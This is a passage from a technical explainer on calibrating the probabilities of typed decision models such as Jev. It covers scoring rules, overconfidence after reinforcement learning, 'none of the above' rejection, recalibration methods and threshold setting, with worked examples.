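Competitors soon followed. Liquid AI's *d1.2* (2026) compares the company's models with Jev, Perplexity's Decider and OpenAI's Decisions API. The d1.2 models can answer "not found" when asked to read a value from a document that doesn't contain it. Liquid AI's *d1-2B* is a smaller model that anyone can download.

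### Open alternatives and the early audit

Many programmers have built open models that work like Jev, and a public leaderboard lists more than 60, according to Li and Wagle. The models use several kinds of readout, the step that turns a model's internal numbers into a probability for each option. Tang and Zheng describe these, among others.

| System | Underlying model | What the readout uses |
|---|---|---|
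| SemIf | Qwen3.5-4B, without further training | Probability of each option's letter |
| JevLite | Qwen3-4B, with further training | Probability of each option's label |
| Laya | ModernBERT-large | A marker placed at each option |
| Open-Jev | DeBERTa-v3-large | An average over the option's name and description |

The readout can affect how easily an option's name skews the model's answer. Sun and colleagues, whose work the audit covers, tested what happens when the names "yes" and "no" conflict with their descriptions. Laya's answers flipped in 76.9% of cases and Open-Jev's in 19.5%, perhaps because Open-Jev uses the whole description. Swapping the names also reduced Jev's chance of ranking a true case above a false one from 82% to 58%, where 50% is guessing. Designers should therefore choose names that match the descriptions.

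Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers on typed decision models that appeared between 19 and 24 September. They found no evidence that the typed readout made answers more accurate than reading label probabilities from a comparable language model. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 21 didn't make this comparison, so they couldn't have shown an improvement. The five that did make it found no improvement either. For example, Yu and Yao trained a special readout and an ordinary one on the same model with the same data, and both reached an average accuracy of 76.1%.

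Jev's clearest advantages were speed and price. In one study of contracts, asking for 17 labels instead of one raised the typical response time only from 1.15 to 1.22 seconds. The increase may be small partly because Jev reads the contract once and uses it for every question, which other systems could do too. The audit covers only the first nine days after Jev's release, and it doesn't prove that all readouts are equally good.

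Li and Wagle later obtained a similar result. Without further training, Qwen3.5-4B answered 81.4% of 231 public test questions correctly, whether they read the option probabilities or let the model write its answer. On six other benchmarks, their readout averaged 78.6% and SemIf's 75.4%, although both used the same model. The details of a readout can therefore matter, even if a special typed readout is unnecessary. When the model reasoned before answering, it got 94.8% of the 231 questions right, but this takes more computation.

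### Rewarding honest probabilities

Training adjusts a model's probabilities to improve its score under a scoring rule. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best score on average. A common example is the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes/no claim, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false.

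If the assistant states 75% and the user wants the appointment, its score is (1 − 0.75)² = 0.0625. If the user doesn't want it, the score is 0.75² = 0.5625. When the true probability is 75%, the average score is

0.75 × 0.0625 + 0.25 × 0.5625 = 0.1875

The table shows the average for other stated probabilities, together with two other scores. One is the plain difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The other is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the outcome that occurred.

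| Stated probability | Brier score | Plain difference | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.210 | 0.450 | 0.61 |
| 75% | 0.1875 | 0.375 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.210 | 0.300 | 0.65 |
| 99% | 0.245 | 0.255 | 1.16 |

The Brier and logarithmic scores are both best when the model states 75%. The plain difference keeps improving as the stated probability rises, so training on it pushes the model to state certainty instead of 75%. The logarithmic score penalizes a confident mistake much more than the Brier score does, and its penalty grows without limit as the stated probability of the true outcome approaches zero.

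If the true probability is p and the model gives s, the average Brier score is p(1 − p) + (s − p)². The second term is the penalty for an inaccurate probability. The first term remains even when s = p, and it is small for claims that are rarely true. The earlier assistant that gives every message 10% averages only 0.09, although it is useless. Brier scores are therefore comparable only between models tested on the same cases.

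The averaged reward described earlier, 1 − (1 − p)² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one, is one point for a correct answer minus the Brier score. JevLite's training combines the Brier score with cross-entropy, another name for the logarithmic score. TypeSafe may reward Jev similarly, but it hasn't said so.

### Reinforcement learning and overconfidence

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and a program gives a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The reward doesn't depend on how confident the model was. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, compared this with supervised training, which uses cross-entropy to teach the model the correct answer directly. They trained three Qwen3 models on 500 examples per task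 and took the probability of the answer token as the model's confidence. These are the results for the largest model, with the average gap between confidence and accuracy in percentage points.

| Training | Common-sense questions: accuracy | Gap | Content moderation: accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5% | 16.8 | 81.8% | 17.3 |
| Supervised | 81.3% | 6.0 | 88.1% | 3.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | 83.8% | 14.8 | 88.8% | 10.7 |

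Reinforcement learning gave the highest accuracy here but left the model badly overconfident, with most confidence values still close to 100%. The model was also overconfident before training. Training narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy, but Yaldiz and colleagues attribute most of that change to better accuracy.

A gap this large can make a threshold ineffective. With 83.8% accuracy and a gap of 14.8 points, confidence must average about 98%. An email assistant with the same figures would send nearly all its invitations without asking, because 98% is above the 90% threshold. If each wrong invitation wastes ten minutes, this would waste an average of 1.6 minutes per message, while asking a question takes only one minute.

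The researchers suggest that the model settles on an answer while it reasons and that the answer token then copies that decision, so the token's probability is close to 100% even if the reasoning was doubtful. They sampled 64 responses per question from the untrained models and concluded that there were no well-calibrated responses for reinforcement learning to favour. When they changed the training to adjust the answer token's probability directly, the gap shrank by up to nine points and accuracy stayed about the same.

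The largest model in the study had only 8 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently. Unlike the supervised models, those trained by reinforcement learning also reasoned before answering, so the study does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of the training method. Still, better accuracy after training is not evidence that the probabilities have improved.

### When the right answer is missing

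Suppose the assistant asks which colleague the sender wants to meet and offers Anna, Ben and Carla as options. The model gives Anna 90%. As Feng explains, a Choice forces an answer, so its probabilities apply only if one of the options is right. The three probabilities would add up to 100% even if the sender meant David. If there is a 30% chance that the sender means somebody else, the probability that it is Anna is 0.7 × 90% = 63%, which is below the 71% threshold for sending invitations.

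TypeSafe recommends adding an option such as "none of the above". *When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) tested this advice with simple sums. One problem was 674 + 27 − 60, which is 641, and the options were 642, 639, 644 and "none". Jev chose 639. Over 100 such problems, Jev picked the right number 99% of the time when that number was listed, but chose "none" only 7% of the time when it was missing.

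Jev usually gave "none" a higher probability when the answer was missing, but not high enough for "none" to win. The researchers therefore used a different rule:

reject the list if p(none) ≥ t; otherwise choose the most probable of the other options

They chose t on 20 separate problems, each with and without the right answer. For sums, the best t was 3%. On the 100 test problems, the share of correct rejections rose from 7% to 79%, while accuracy when the answer was present fell only from 99% to 97%. For the total price of a purchase, correct rejections rose from 24% to 79%, but accuracy fell from 94% to 86%.

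The 3% threshold mainly corrects for a p(none) that is far too low. If p(none) were calibrated, a threshold of 3% would mean that accepting a bad list was 32 times as bad as rejecting a good one, but the researchers gave both mistakes equal weight. For sums, the rule gains 72 points when the answer is missing and loses two when it is present, so if both mistakes are equally bad, it is worthwhile once the answer is missing from more than about 3% of lists.

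Asking a yes/no question about each number worked better, and correctly rejected all three in 99% of the problems with no right answer. The advantage shrank with longer calculations, and with five operations this method rejected all three in 66% of such problems. When the researchers supplied the correct result in the input, Jev made no mistakes with any of the methods, so it is best to let ordinary code do the arithmetic. Jev also made no mistakes on refund policies and simple eligibility rules, so "none" doesn't fail on every kind of question.

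*Benchmarking candidate coverage and rejection policy transfer in typed decision models* (2026) measured rejection on short requests to a digital assistant, using a set of 150 possible purposes. In the first test, the list of answers had five purposes plus "none". In the second, a search program picked ten purposes for the list, and some requests fitted none of the 150. The table shows how often each model chose "none" without a special threshold.

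| Model | Five purposes: answer missing | Five purposes: answer present | Ten purposes: request fits none of the 150 | Ten purposes: answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | 86.0% | 27.7% | 99.0% | 48.8% |
| Jev | 63.7% | 3.3% | 75.0% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.0% | 3.7% | 63.0% | 2.4% |

Laya missed the fewest bad lists but, in the second test, rejected almost half of the good ones. If most requests fit one of the purposes, Jev is usually the better choice, unless a wrong answer is much worse than an unnecessary rejection.

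A threshold for "none" that was fitted to one task may not work on another. A threshold of 6%, fitted to Jev's answers about encyclopedia entries, detected 92.2% of missing answers on questions about emotions, but it rejected 69.3% of the lists that contained the right answer. The threshold fitted to the emotion questions was 100%, which switched rejection off on every task. A new threshold fitted to 80 pairs of labelled examples from news articles detected 82.5% of missing answers on that task and rejected only 3.3% of the lists that contained the right answer. A team that adds a new kind of question should therefore collect some labelled examples of it first.

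Lists with more than one right answer cause the opposite problem. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (2026) describes a case with two correct passages in which three decision models, including Jev, all gave one passage more than 90% and the other less than 10%. A program that drops options below 10% would have dropped a correct answer. If several options can be right, asking a yes/no question about each is safer. Liquid AI offers a question type that does this in a single request and gives each option its own probability.

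### Deciding with a range of probabilities

Inaccurate probabilities can make a cost-based rule worse than taking the top answer. *TypedBench* (2026) found this when models set the priority of support tickets. For the two most accurate models, using the probabilities raised costs whenever setting a priority too low was treated as a worse mistake than setting it too high. For weaker models, using them reduced costs.

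Porcedda (2026), in *Jev thinks "I don't know", but doesn't say it*, tested Jev on 92 problems with exactly known probabilities, each written in several ways. For example, if a box holds 800 objects of one kind and 200 of another, a randomly drawn object has an 80% probability of being the first kind. Jev's probabilities were off by an average of 8 percentage points when the question was a Noul, 11 when it was a Score, and 24 when it was a Choice between "True" and "False".

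Porcedda suggests that a Choice leaves out a third possibility, "unresolved", and rescales the other two to add up to 100%. Suppose the model gives 40.0% to true, 36.7% to unresolved and 23.3% to false. Leaving out unresolved raises the probability of true to 40.0/(40.0 + 23.3) = 63.2%. A program that receives only the 63.2% cannot detect that more than a third of the probability was unresolved.

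In Porcedda's example, a program has to decide whether to approve a transaction. It can treat the claim that the transaction should go through as true, treat it as false, or defer to a person. A mistake carries a loss of 100, and deferral carries a loss of 45. The program could use the raw 63.2%, or reverse the rescaling to get a corrected 40.0%. It could also keep all three parts, which puts the probability that the claim is true between 40.0%, if none of the unresolved part is true, and 76.7%, if all of it is. The table gives the highest expected loss for each action over this range.

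| Output used | Treat as true | Treat as false | Defer | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw: 63.2% | 36.8 | 63.2 | 45 | Treat as true |
| Corrected: 40.0% | 60.0 | 40.0 | 45 | Treat as false |
| Range: 40.0% to 76.7% | 60.0 | 76.7 | 45 | Defer |

The last row uses the minimax rule, which picks the action whose worst expected loss is smallest. The decision to defer depends on this cautious rule as well as on the range. At the midpoint of the range, about 58%, treating the claim as true has an expected loss of 41.7, which is lower than that of deferring. The corrected 40.0% is also the bottom of the range, so it is right only if none of the unresolved part is true. In that case, the expected loss from deferring is 5 higher than necessary.

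On the 92 problems, the correction reduced the average error of Choice answers from 24 to 12 points. Porcedda fitted the correction to the same problems, so it may do less well on others. The true probability was on average 7 points outside the range, but this figure isn't comparable with the other two because the ranges averaged 29 points wide, and a wide range is easier to hit. Porcedda also says the results don't prove that Jev represents a third truth value internally.

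A program can use a range of probabilities in the same way when the range comes from another source, such as two wordings of a question. Suppose the email assistant gets 62% from one wording and 82% from the other. If it can't ask the user, the worst-case expected loss is 3.8 minutes for sending the invitations and about 3.3 for doing nothing, so under the minimax rule it does nothing. At the midpoint of 72%, sending them would be slightly better. If the assistant can ask a one-minute question, the disagreement doesn't matter, because asking is the best choice anywhere between 25% and 90%.

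## Testing and correcting the probabilities

Comparing a model's answers with each other can reveal contradictions, but a designer needs cases with known answers to check whether claims given a 90% probability are true nine times out of ten.

### A reliability table

Suppose the email assistant's designers log its probability that the user wants an appointment for each of 1,000 messages, and later record whether the user wanted one. They group the messages by probability and compare each group's average probability with the share of its messages for which the user wanted an appointment. In these invented figures, two of the group boundaries, 25% and 90%, are the thresholds for the version of the assistant that can ask.

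| Stated probability | Assistant | Messages | Average stated | Appointments wanted | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–25% | does nothing | 700 | 5% | 28 (4%) | 1 |
| 25–50% | asks | 80 | 35% | 24 (30%) | 5 |
| 50–75% | asks | 60 | 60% | 33 (55%) | 5 |
| 75–90% | asks | 60 | 80% | 42 (70%) | 10 |
| 90–100% | acts | 100 | 95% | 75 (75%) | 20 |

The usual summary of such a table is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It is the average gap, with each group weighted by its share of the messages:

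0.70 × 1 + 0.08 × 5 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.06 × 10 + 0.10 × 20 = 4 points

A four-point error can still do harm, because the largest gap is in the group where the assistant acts. A wrong invitation wastes ten minutes. If 95% of these users wanted an appointment, sending invitations without asking would waste an average of half a minute per message, less than the one minute a question takes. Only 75% want one, so the average waste is 2.5 minutes. Over 100 messages, that is 250 minutes, compared with 100 minutes for asking.

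Real models make errors of this size. In *Jev in Medicine*, Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho (2026) gave Jev 915 multiple-choice questions about difficult diagnoses. When Jev gave its answer a probability of at least 90%, the answer was correct 75.9% of the time.

### What the average hides

The other four gaps in the table do no harm. Asking is the best choice anywhere between 25% and 90%, so it makes no difference if the assistant gives a message 80% when the true probability is 70%. The ECE still includes these gaps because its formula does not use the thresholds. The ECE also depends on how many easy cases the test includes. If the designers added 9,000 newsletters to which the assistant correctly gives almost 0%, the ECE would fall from 4 points to 0.4, but the assistant would waste just as much time on the original messages.

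A group can also look accurate because opposite errors cancel. Suppose the assistant assigns a probability of 80% to each of 100 messages from clients and 100 from colleagues, and the true shares are 95% and 65%. The true shares average 80%, so the gap is zero, although the assistant should send invitations to the clients without asking. In *TypedBench*, the same model could be overconfident on one question and underconfident on another, and the paper recommends correcting each question separately.

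The measured gap also depends on how the messages are grouped. If half of the 100 messages in the top group had a stated 91% and were all true, and the other half had a stated 99% and were true half the time, the group would still show a gap of 20 points. Splitting it by stated probability would give gaps of 9 and 49 points, averaging 29. But small groups produce gaps by chance. With 20 messages per group, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an average gap of about 8 points at a probability of 75%. According to *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026), *TypedBench* therefore compares each model's error with the error a perfectly calibrated model would show on the same number of cases.

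*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) criticizes the ECE because it can jump when predictions barely change. For example, a model that gives each of 100 messages a probability of 50% has an ECE of zero if half of them are true. If a new version gives the true messages 50.1% and the others 49.9%, it separates the two kinds perfectly. But if a group boundary lies at 50%, its ECE rises to about 50 points. Such jumps don't always occur in practice. In the medical tests, grouping the answers differently changed each model's ECE by at most half a point.

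### Temperature, Platt and isotonic corrections

With labelled cases, the designers can fit a formula that turns each stated probability into a more accurate one. The two simplest methods work on the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. A probability of 95% has odds of 19 and log-odds of 2.94.

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by one number, T. Platt scaling multiplies them by a number b and adds a number a:

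new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Temperature scaling is the special case in which a is zero and b is 1/T. Isotonic regression fits a series of steps instead of a fixed formula. The steps stay as close as possible to the observed shares and never go down as the stated probability goes up.

The table shows all three methods fitted to the 1,000 messages, with each message treated as if it had its group's average probability. The first two methods are fitted to give the best logarithmic score.

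| Stated | Observed | Temperature (T = 1.12) | Platt (a = −0.62, b = 0.79) | Isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4% | 7% | 5% | 4% |
| 35% | 30% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| 60% | 55% | 59% | 43% | 55% |
| 80% | 70% | 77% | 62% | 70% |
| 95% | 75% | 93% | 85% | 75% |

Temperature scaling fails here because it moves all probabilities either towards 50% or away from it, so it can't lower the high ones without raising the low ones. A temperature of 2.7 would turn 95% into 75%, but it would also turn 5% into 25%, which would worsen the fit for 700 messages. The best compromise leaves the top group at 93%, so the assistant keeps sending unwanted invitations.

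Platt scaling can also shift all the probabilities down. It lowers the top group to 85%, so the assistant correctly asks. But the errors in this example don't follow a straight line in log-odds, and Platt scaling makes the 60% group's probability less accurate, moving it from 5 points too high to 12 points too low.

Isotonic regression matches the observed shares exactly, because they already rise from group to group. If 48 of the 60 messages in the fourth group had been true, or 80%, its share would have been higher than the last group's. Isotonic regression would then have given both groups 123/160, or 77%, and the assistant could no longer have told them apart. The method can follow any rising pattern, including an accidental one, so it usually needs more data than the other two methods. Outside the range of the labelled cases, it can only extend the last step.

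In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale*, Rafe and Das (2026) corrected Jev's probabilities for 16 yes/no questions about police reports of road crashes in Texas, such as whether a driver was tired. Three people labelled 400 reports, which gave 2,416 usable answers. Jev's average probability was 4.8%, but only 2.7% of the claims were true. The fitted values were −0.82 for a and 1.63 for b, which turn 50% into 31% and 95% into 98%. The high probabilities were too low, unlike in the email example. Platt scaling and isotonic regression both cut the ECE from 2.3 points to 0.7.

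The two researchers fitted each correction on half of the reports and tested it on the other half. They kept all the answers about one report in the same half so that no correction was tested on a report used to fit it. The email designers should likewise keep whole conversations together. Even a test on separate data may not be enough if later cases are of a different kind. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* cites a Turkish model for which temperature scaling reduced the error on development data but raised it from 2.7 to 4.5 points on new support questions.

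The number of true cases often matters more than the total number of labels. Rafe and Das fitted a separate correction only for questions with at least 20 true cases. Eleven questions had that many, and the correction helped on ten of them. If one message in ten calls for an appointment, finding 20 true cases means labelling about 200 messages. For a claim that is true once in 500 cases, it would mean labelling a random sample of about 10,000.

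Rare claims cause another problem for Jev, because it gives probabilities to two decimal places and the lowest in this study was 0.01, or 1%. Only about 0.2% of the reports mentioned a pregnancy, so Jev's average probability for that question had to be at least five times too high. A correction can replace 1% with a smaller number, but it can't distinguish between reports that all received 1%.

### When the base rate changes

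Sometimes the designers know why the probabilities are wrong and can correct them without new labels. Suppose they trained the assistant on a set of messages, half of which called for an appointment, as Horvitz's group did with LookOut. Suppose also that its probabilities were accurate on those messages, but only a tenth of the messages in the user's inbox call for an appointment.

A stated 90% means odds of 9 to 1. The odds before reading the message were 1 to 1 in training, so the wording contributed a likelihood ratio of 9. In the inbox the prior odds are 1 to 9, and 9 × 1/9 is 1, so the correct probability is 50%. In general,

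new odds = stated odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

We can check this by counting. Suppose the software gives a 90% probability to 45% of the messages that call for an appointment and to 5% of those that don't. In a training set with 500 messages of each kind, that is 225 and 25 messages, so 90% of them (225 out of 250) do call for an appointment. In an inbox where 100 messages call for an appointment and 900 don't, it is 45 of each, so only 50% do.

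The correction subtracts 2.2 from the log-odds of every stated probability. A stated 50% becomes 10%, and only a stated 98.8% or more reaches the 90% needed to act. This is Platt scaling with the slope b fixed at 1. Temperature scaling can't make this correction because it always leaves 50% unchanged.

The correction assumes that each kind of message has kept its usual wording and only the mix has changed. If the company moves routine meetings to a booking page, messages that still mention a time may mostly be about something else. The likelihood ratio is then no longer 9, and the designers need new labels. The correction also requires the old base rate. TypeSafe has not published Jev's training data, so outsiders cannot calculate the correction for Jev.

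### Jev on 37 datasets

Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) ran the largest test of Jev's probabilities so far in *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*. They converted 37 public datasets, on subjects from film reviews to contract clauses, into questions for Jev 1.13. The 346,009 requests cost less than $10 in total. They wrote one template for each dataset, tried it on 20 examples and then left it unchanged. Two open language models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-E4B, answered the same questions.

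For Choice questions, the researchers compared the probability of Jev's top answer with how often that answer was right. Over 279,925 answers from 22 datasets, Jev's expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.8 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for Qwen and 20.8 for Gemma. Three large datasets supplied 63% of these answers, so the pooled figure mostly reflects those three. Jev's average was 6.1 points when every dataset counted equally. Over all 33 datasets with a Choice or yes/no question, Jev and Qwen were about level, at 7.4 and 7.5 points.

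Jev's ECE varied widely between datasets. It was 0.3 points for identifying the language of a text and 27.9 points for naming the emotion in a short message. Jev was overconfident on 20 of the 22 Choice datasets, and its calibration error was largest where it was least accurate. A team with a new and difficult task should therefore not expect an ECE as low as 2.8 points.

The yes/no probabilities were less accurate. On eight datasets with a single yes/no question, Jev's average probability of "yes" was 46.5%, while the true share was 51.8%, and the ECE was 5.2 points. When a request asked about many labels at once, Jev's probabilities were too high, averaging 20.9% for "yes" when only 4.1% of the labels applied, and the ECE was 16.8 points. In one dataset, usually only one or two of 28 possible emotions apply to each text, but Jev can't take this into account because it answers each question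 separately.

A better threshold can fix much of the problem. In UNFAIR-ToS, a collection of sentences from online terms of service, Jev had to find eight kinds of unfair clause. The researchers used the F₁ score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most of the unfair clauses and raises few false alarms. Jev's score rose from 0.50 with a threshold of 50% to 0.75 with a separate threshold for each kind of clause, chosen on 1,000 training examples. Jev had already ranked the clauses almost perfectly, but 50% was the wrong cut-off. Qwen also improved, from 0.58 to 0.76.

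The same treatment left Jev's score at 0.20 on a dataset of German consumer contracts, where the task was to find legally void clauses, because Jev could not separate void clauses from valid ones well enough. F₁ also doesn't account for the costs of the two kinds of mistake, so a company that knows those costs should use them, rather than F₁, to choose its thresholds.

Other tests rank the question types differently. On Porcedda's problems with known probabilities, Choice answers were much less accurate than yes/no answers. Tang and Zheng report that, on another task, asking a yes/no question about each option and rescaling the answers to add up to 100% gave much better calibration than a Choice. One likely reason for the difference is that most questions in the 37 datasets have a clear answer, so a good model can be both nearly certain and right. In Porcedda's problems, the correct response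 was often an intermediate probability such as 60%, so a model that favours extreme answers does badly on them.

### Molas's objection

*Jev can't be calibrated* (Molas, 2026) argues that no result of this kind can guarantee accurate probabilities for a new user, because calibration depends on the data as well as the model. Two companies may define spam the same way but receive different mail. Jev gives both the same probability for the same message, so its probabilities may be accurate for one company and wrong for the other.

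In the earlier example, the assistant gives 50 messages an 80% probability of calling for an appointment. This is accurate because 30 of them certainly do and the other 20 have an even chance. In another inbox, the assistant gives the same 80% to 50 messages, but only 10 certainly call for an appointment and 40 have an even chance. Users there want an appointment in only about 30 cases, or 60%. The same model is now inaccurate because the mix of messages it can't tell apart has changed.

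A model that gave the true probability for every message would be calibrated for any mix of messages. It would still fail if two users wanted different things from identical messages, unless the request included information about the user. Designers can include some of that information, such as how often the user makes appointments, but they have to test whether the model uses it properly.

Deußer and colleagues show that Jev was close to calibrated on many public datasets, which is compatible with Molas's argument. Molas is right that this can't be assumed for other data, and the range from 0.3 to 27.9 points supports him. So does another part of the same study, in which Jev chose moves in five games. Its ECE there was between 10 and 47 points, although some of that error arose because several moves can be equally good and, in some of the games, the researchers counted only one as correct.

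Public datasets may also make Jev look better than it would on private data. Jev was more accurate on the calculation-heavy subjects of the MMLU exam collection than on its other subjects. Both open models did worse on the calculation-heavy subjects, and TypeSafe itself lists arithmetic as a weakness. The researchers think the most plausible explanation is that Jev saw MMLU questions in training, but they could not confirm it.

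Molas recommends treating Jev's numbers as scores that rank cases well, and fitting Platt scaling on a few hundred of your own labelled examples. This takes little effort compared with the time lost in the email example, where relying on the incorrect 95% figure wasted an extra 150 minutes per 1,000 messages.

### Calibrated but useless

The earlier assistant, which gives every message a probability of 10%, is calibrated because 10% is the true share in its inbox, but it can't distinguish one message from another. Since 10% is below the 25% threshold for asking, it never asks or acts. Over 1,000 messages, it misses 100 cases at 4 minutes each, so users lose 400 minutes.

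A model that recognizes wording like that of the Thursday message again gives 75% to 72 messages, of which 54 call for an appointment, and 5% to the other 928, of which 46 do. This model is calibrated too, but the assistant now asks 72 questions and misses 46 appointments. At one minute per question and four per missed appointment, that takes 72 + 46 × 4 = 256 minutes. The saving of 144 minutes comes entirely from better discrimination.

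None of the three corrections can provide this, because they never reverse the order of two cases. On the difficult diagnoses, raising the cut-off from 80% to 90% halved the share of answers that Jev could give by itself, from 34.3% to 17.3%, but raised their accuracy only from 74.5% to 75.9%. Recalibration could replace the stated 90% with 76%, in line with the measured accuracy, but a program that needs 90% would then pass nearly every case to a doctor.

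A poorly calibrated model can be just as useful as a well-calibrated one if its designers have labelled cases to set the threshold. On medical exam questions, Jev had an expected calibration error of 6.3 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol had 14.6. When Madrid-García and Merino-Barbancho accepted only about the most confident half of each model's answers, 93.9% of Jev's were right and 94.2% of GPT-6 Sol's. GPT-6 Sol was more accurate overall, and its probabilities, though inflated, still ranked its answers well enough.

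ICLR Blogposts uses the example of a bank that grants loans to show what calibration provides. If the probabilities of default are calibrated, the bank can calculate its average profit at any threshold before any borrower has repaid or defaulted. If those probabilities don't separate good borrowers from bad ones, the bank will correctly predict that it can't make money.

### Threshold calibration

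The email designers can make a similar forecast from the stated probabilities in the reliability table, and later compare it with what happened.

| Action | Messages | Predicted loss (minutes) | Actual loss (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 700 | 140 | 112 |
| Ask | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Act | 100 | 50 | 250 |
| Total | 1,000 | 390 | 562 |

In *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration*, Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues call the difference between predicted and actual average loss the reliability gap. Here the gap is 172 minutes per 1,000 messages, or about ten seconds per message. The designers can close it without correcting every probability, as long as the average stated probability matches the observed share both among the messages on which the assistant acts and among those on which it does nothing.

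Errors within a group can then cancel out, which is harmless only while the threshold stays the same. Suppose half of the messages above 90% have a stated probability of 92% and a true frequency of 96%, and the other half have a stated probability of 98% and a true frequency of 94%. Both averages are 95%, so the predicted loss is right. If the designers then also count the guests' time, a wrong invitation costs 20 minutes and the threshold rises to 95%. The assistant now acts only on the second half, where the predicted loss is 0.4 minutes per message but the actual loss is 1.2, more than the cost of asking.

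Threshold calibration requires correct predictions for every threshold and every pair of costs. For a simple yes/no claim, this is ordinary calibration. The requirement matters more for forecasts of a quantity, which Sahoo and colleagues study. In one of their examples, a model gives a probability for every possible length of a patient's hospital stay, and the hospital schedules a new patient if a current one will probably leave within a certain number of days.

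The usual test for these forecasts checks averages over all patients. For example, if the model gives each patient a date by which they have a 30% chance of leaving, then 30% of patients should leave by their date. A model can pass this test and still be wrong about the patients it expects to leave early, on whom the hospital's decisions depend. Threshold calibration applies the test separately to the patients on each side of every possible cut-off. The researchers prove that predicted and actual losses agree for all threshold decisions if and only if the model passes this stricter test.

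The correction finds the cut-off with the largest error, splits the cases there, and applies isotonic regression to each part. It repeats this until no cut-off has an error above a chosen limit. In tests on hospital stays, local wealth estimated from satellite images, and several standard datasets, the correction reduced the reliability gap more than the other methods, and the decisions were about as good or better. But a model that gives every patient the same overall distribution also passes the test, and a hospital using it would predict its losses accurately while still making poor decisions.

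For yes/no claims, *Scalable Utility-Aware Multiclass Calibration* (2025) describes a related measure called cutoff calibration. It is the largest total excess or shortfall in any range of probabilities, as a share of all cases. In the reliability table, the stated probabilities add up to 242 appointments, but users wanted 202. All five groups err in the same direction, so the largest excess is the full difference of 40, or 4 percentage points. According to *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025), researchers introduced this measure because stricter ones take too many cases to estimate.

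If the cutoff error is small, no correction that keeps the cases in the same order can improve a threshold decision by much, but one that changes the order might still help. For example, if the assistant gives 80% to both clients and colleagues, but the true figures are 95% for clients and 65% for colleagues, treating the groups separately would avoid the questions in client cases.

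## Setting a threshold from data and keeping its error rate

A company may promise that at least 95% of its software's automatic decisions will be right, instead of assigning a loss to each mistake. Customers can easily understand such a promise. A designer can choose a threshold to meet it by counting right and wrong answers in labelled cases. Keeping the promise on later cases is harder, because the software may have done unusually well on the labelled cases by chance, and the kinds of cases it receives may change.

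### Coverage and selective accuracy

For the program that forwards messages to departments and sends doubtful ones to a clerk, selective accuracy is the share of automatically forwarded messages that reach the right department. The table gives this figure and the coverage for an invented sample of 1,000 labelled messages.

| Threshold | Forwarded automatically | Wrong | Coverage | Selective accuracy |
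|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1,000 | 120 | 100% | 88.0% |
| 70% | 850 | 60 | 85% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 700 | 35 | 70% | 95.0% |
| 90% | 500 | 15 | 50% | 97.0% |
| 95% | 300 | 4 | 30% | 98.7% |
| 99% | 50 | 0 | 5% | 100% |

Raising the threshold makes the program more accurate but leaves more work for the clerk. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (Kashani Motlagh, Davis and colleagues, 2022) explains that designers usually set a minimum for either accuracy or the share of answers accepted, then make the other as high as possible. A program that accepts only its single most confident answer may be 100% accurate, but it would be useless. With a minimum accuracy of 95%, the best threshold in this table appears to be 80%.

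The 95% is an average over all the forwarded messages. Of the 200 messages with probabilities between 80% and 90%, the program gets only 180 right, or 90%, but messages with higher probabilities raise the average. Chow's rule compares each case separately with the cost of a review, so it may give a different threshold.

### Why the lowest passing threshold often fails

Selective accuracy at the 80% threshold is 95.0% in the sample, but it will probably be a little different across all future messages. With 700 messages, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 700), or 0.8 percentage points. A threshold with a true accuracy of 94.2% or 95.8% could easily score 95.0% in this sample.

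A designer who picks the lowest threshold that meets a 95% target on the sample will nearly always get a sample accuracy close to 95%. The true accuracy is then about as likely to be below 95% as above it. Brom and Weigang give this argument as a rule of thumb, not a proof, but they also measured how often the true accuracy falls below the target. In their main tests, this happened for 39% to 53% of samples whenever the target was high enough to make the program defer some cases.

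With a larger sample, shortfalls are typically smaller but not much rarer, because the designer stops even closer to 95%. The remedy is to require a safety margin that depends on the number of cases.

### Learn then Test

Learn then Test, a method by Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues, accepts a threshold only if the data support it. The designer first fixes a list of thresholds and an acceptable risk of choosing a bad one, here 5%. Starting with the highest threshold, the designer calculates the chance of seeing as few errors as the data show if the true selective accuracy were only 95%. If that chance is at most 5%, the threshold passes and the designer tries the next one down. At the first failure, the designer stops and uses the last threshold that passed.

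| Threshold | Forwarded | Errors | Errors expected at 95% accuracy | Chance of so few errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.7% | too few cases, skip |
| 95% | 300 | 4 | 15 | 0.07% | passes |
| 90% | 500 | 15 | 25 | 2.0% | passes |
| 80% | 700 | 35 | 35 | over 50% | fails, stop |

The designer skips the 99% threshold because 50 cases are too few to pass the test, even with no errors. This leaves a threshold of 90%, which reduces coverage from 70% to 50%. A longer list of candidate thresholds would probably have included a usable one between 80% and 90%.

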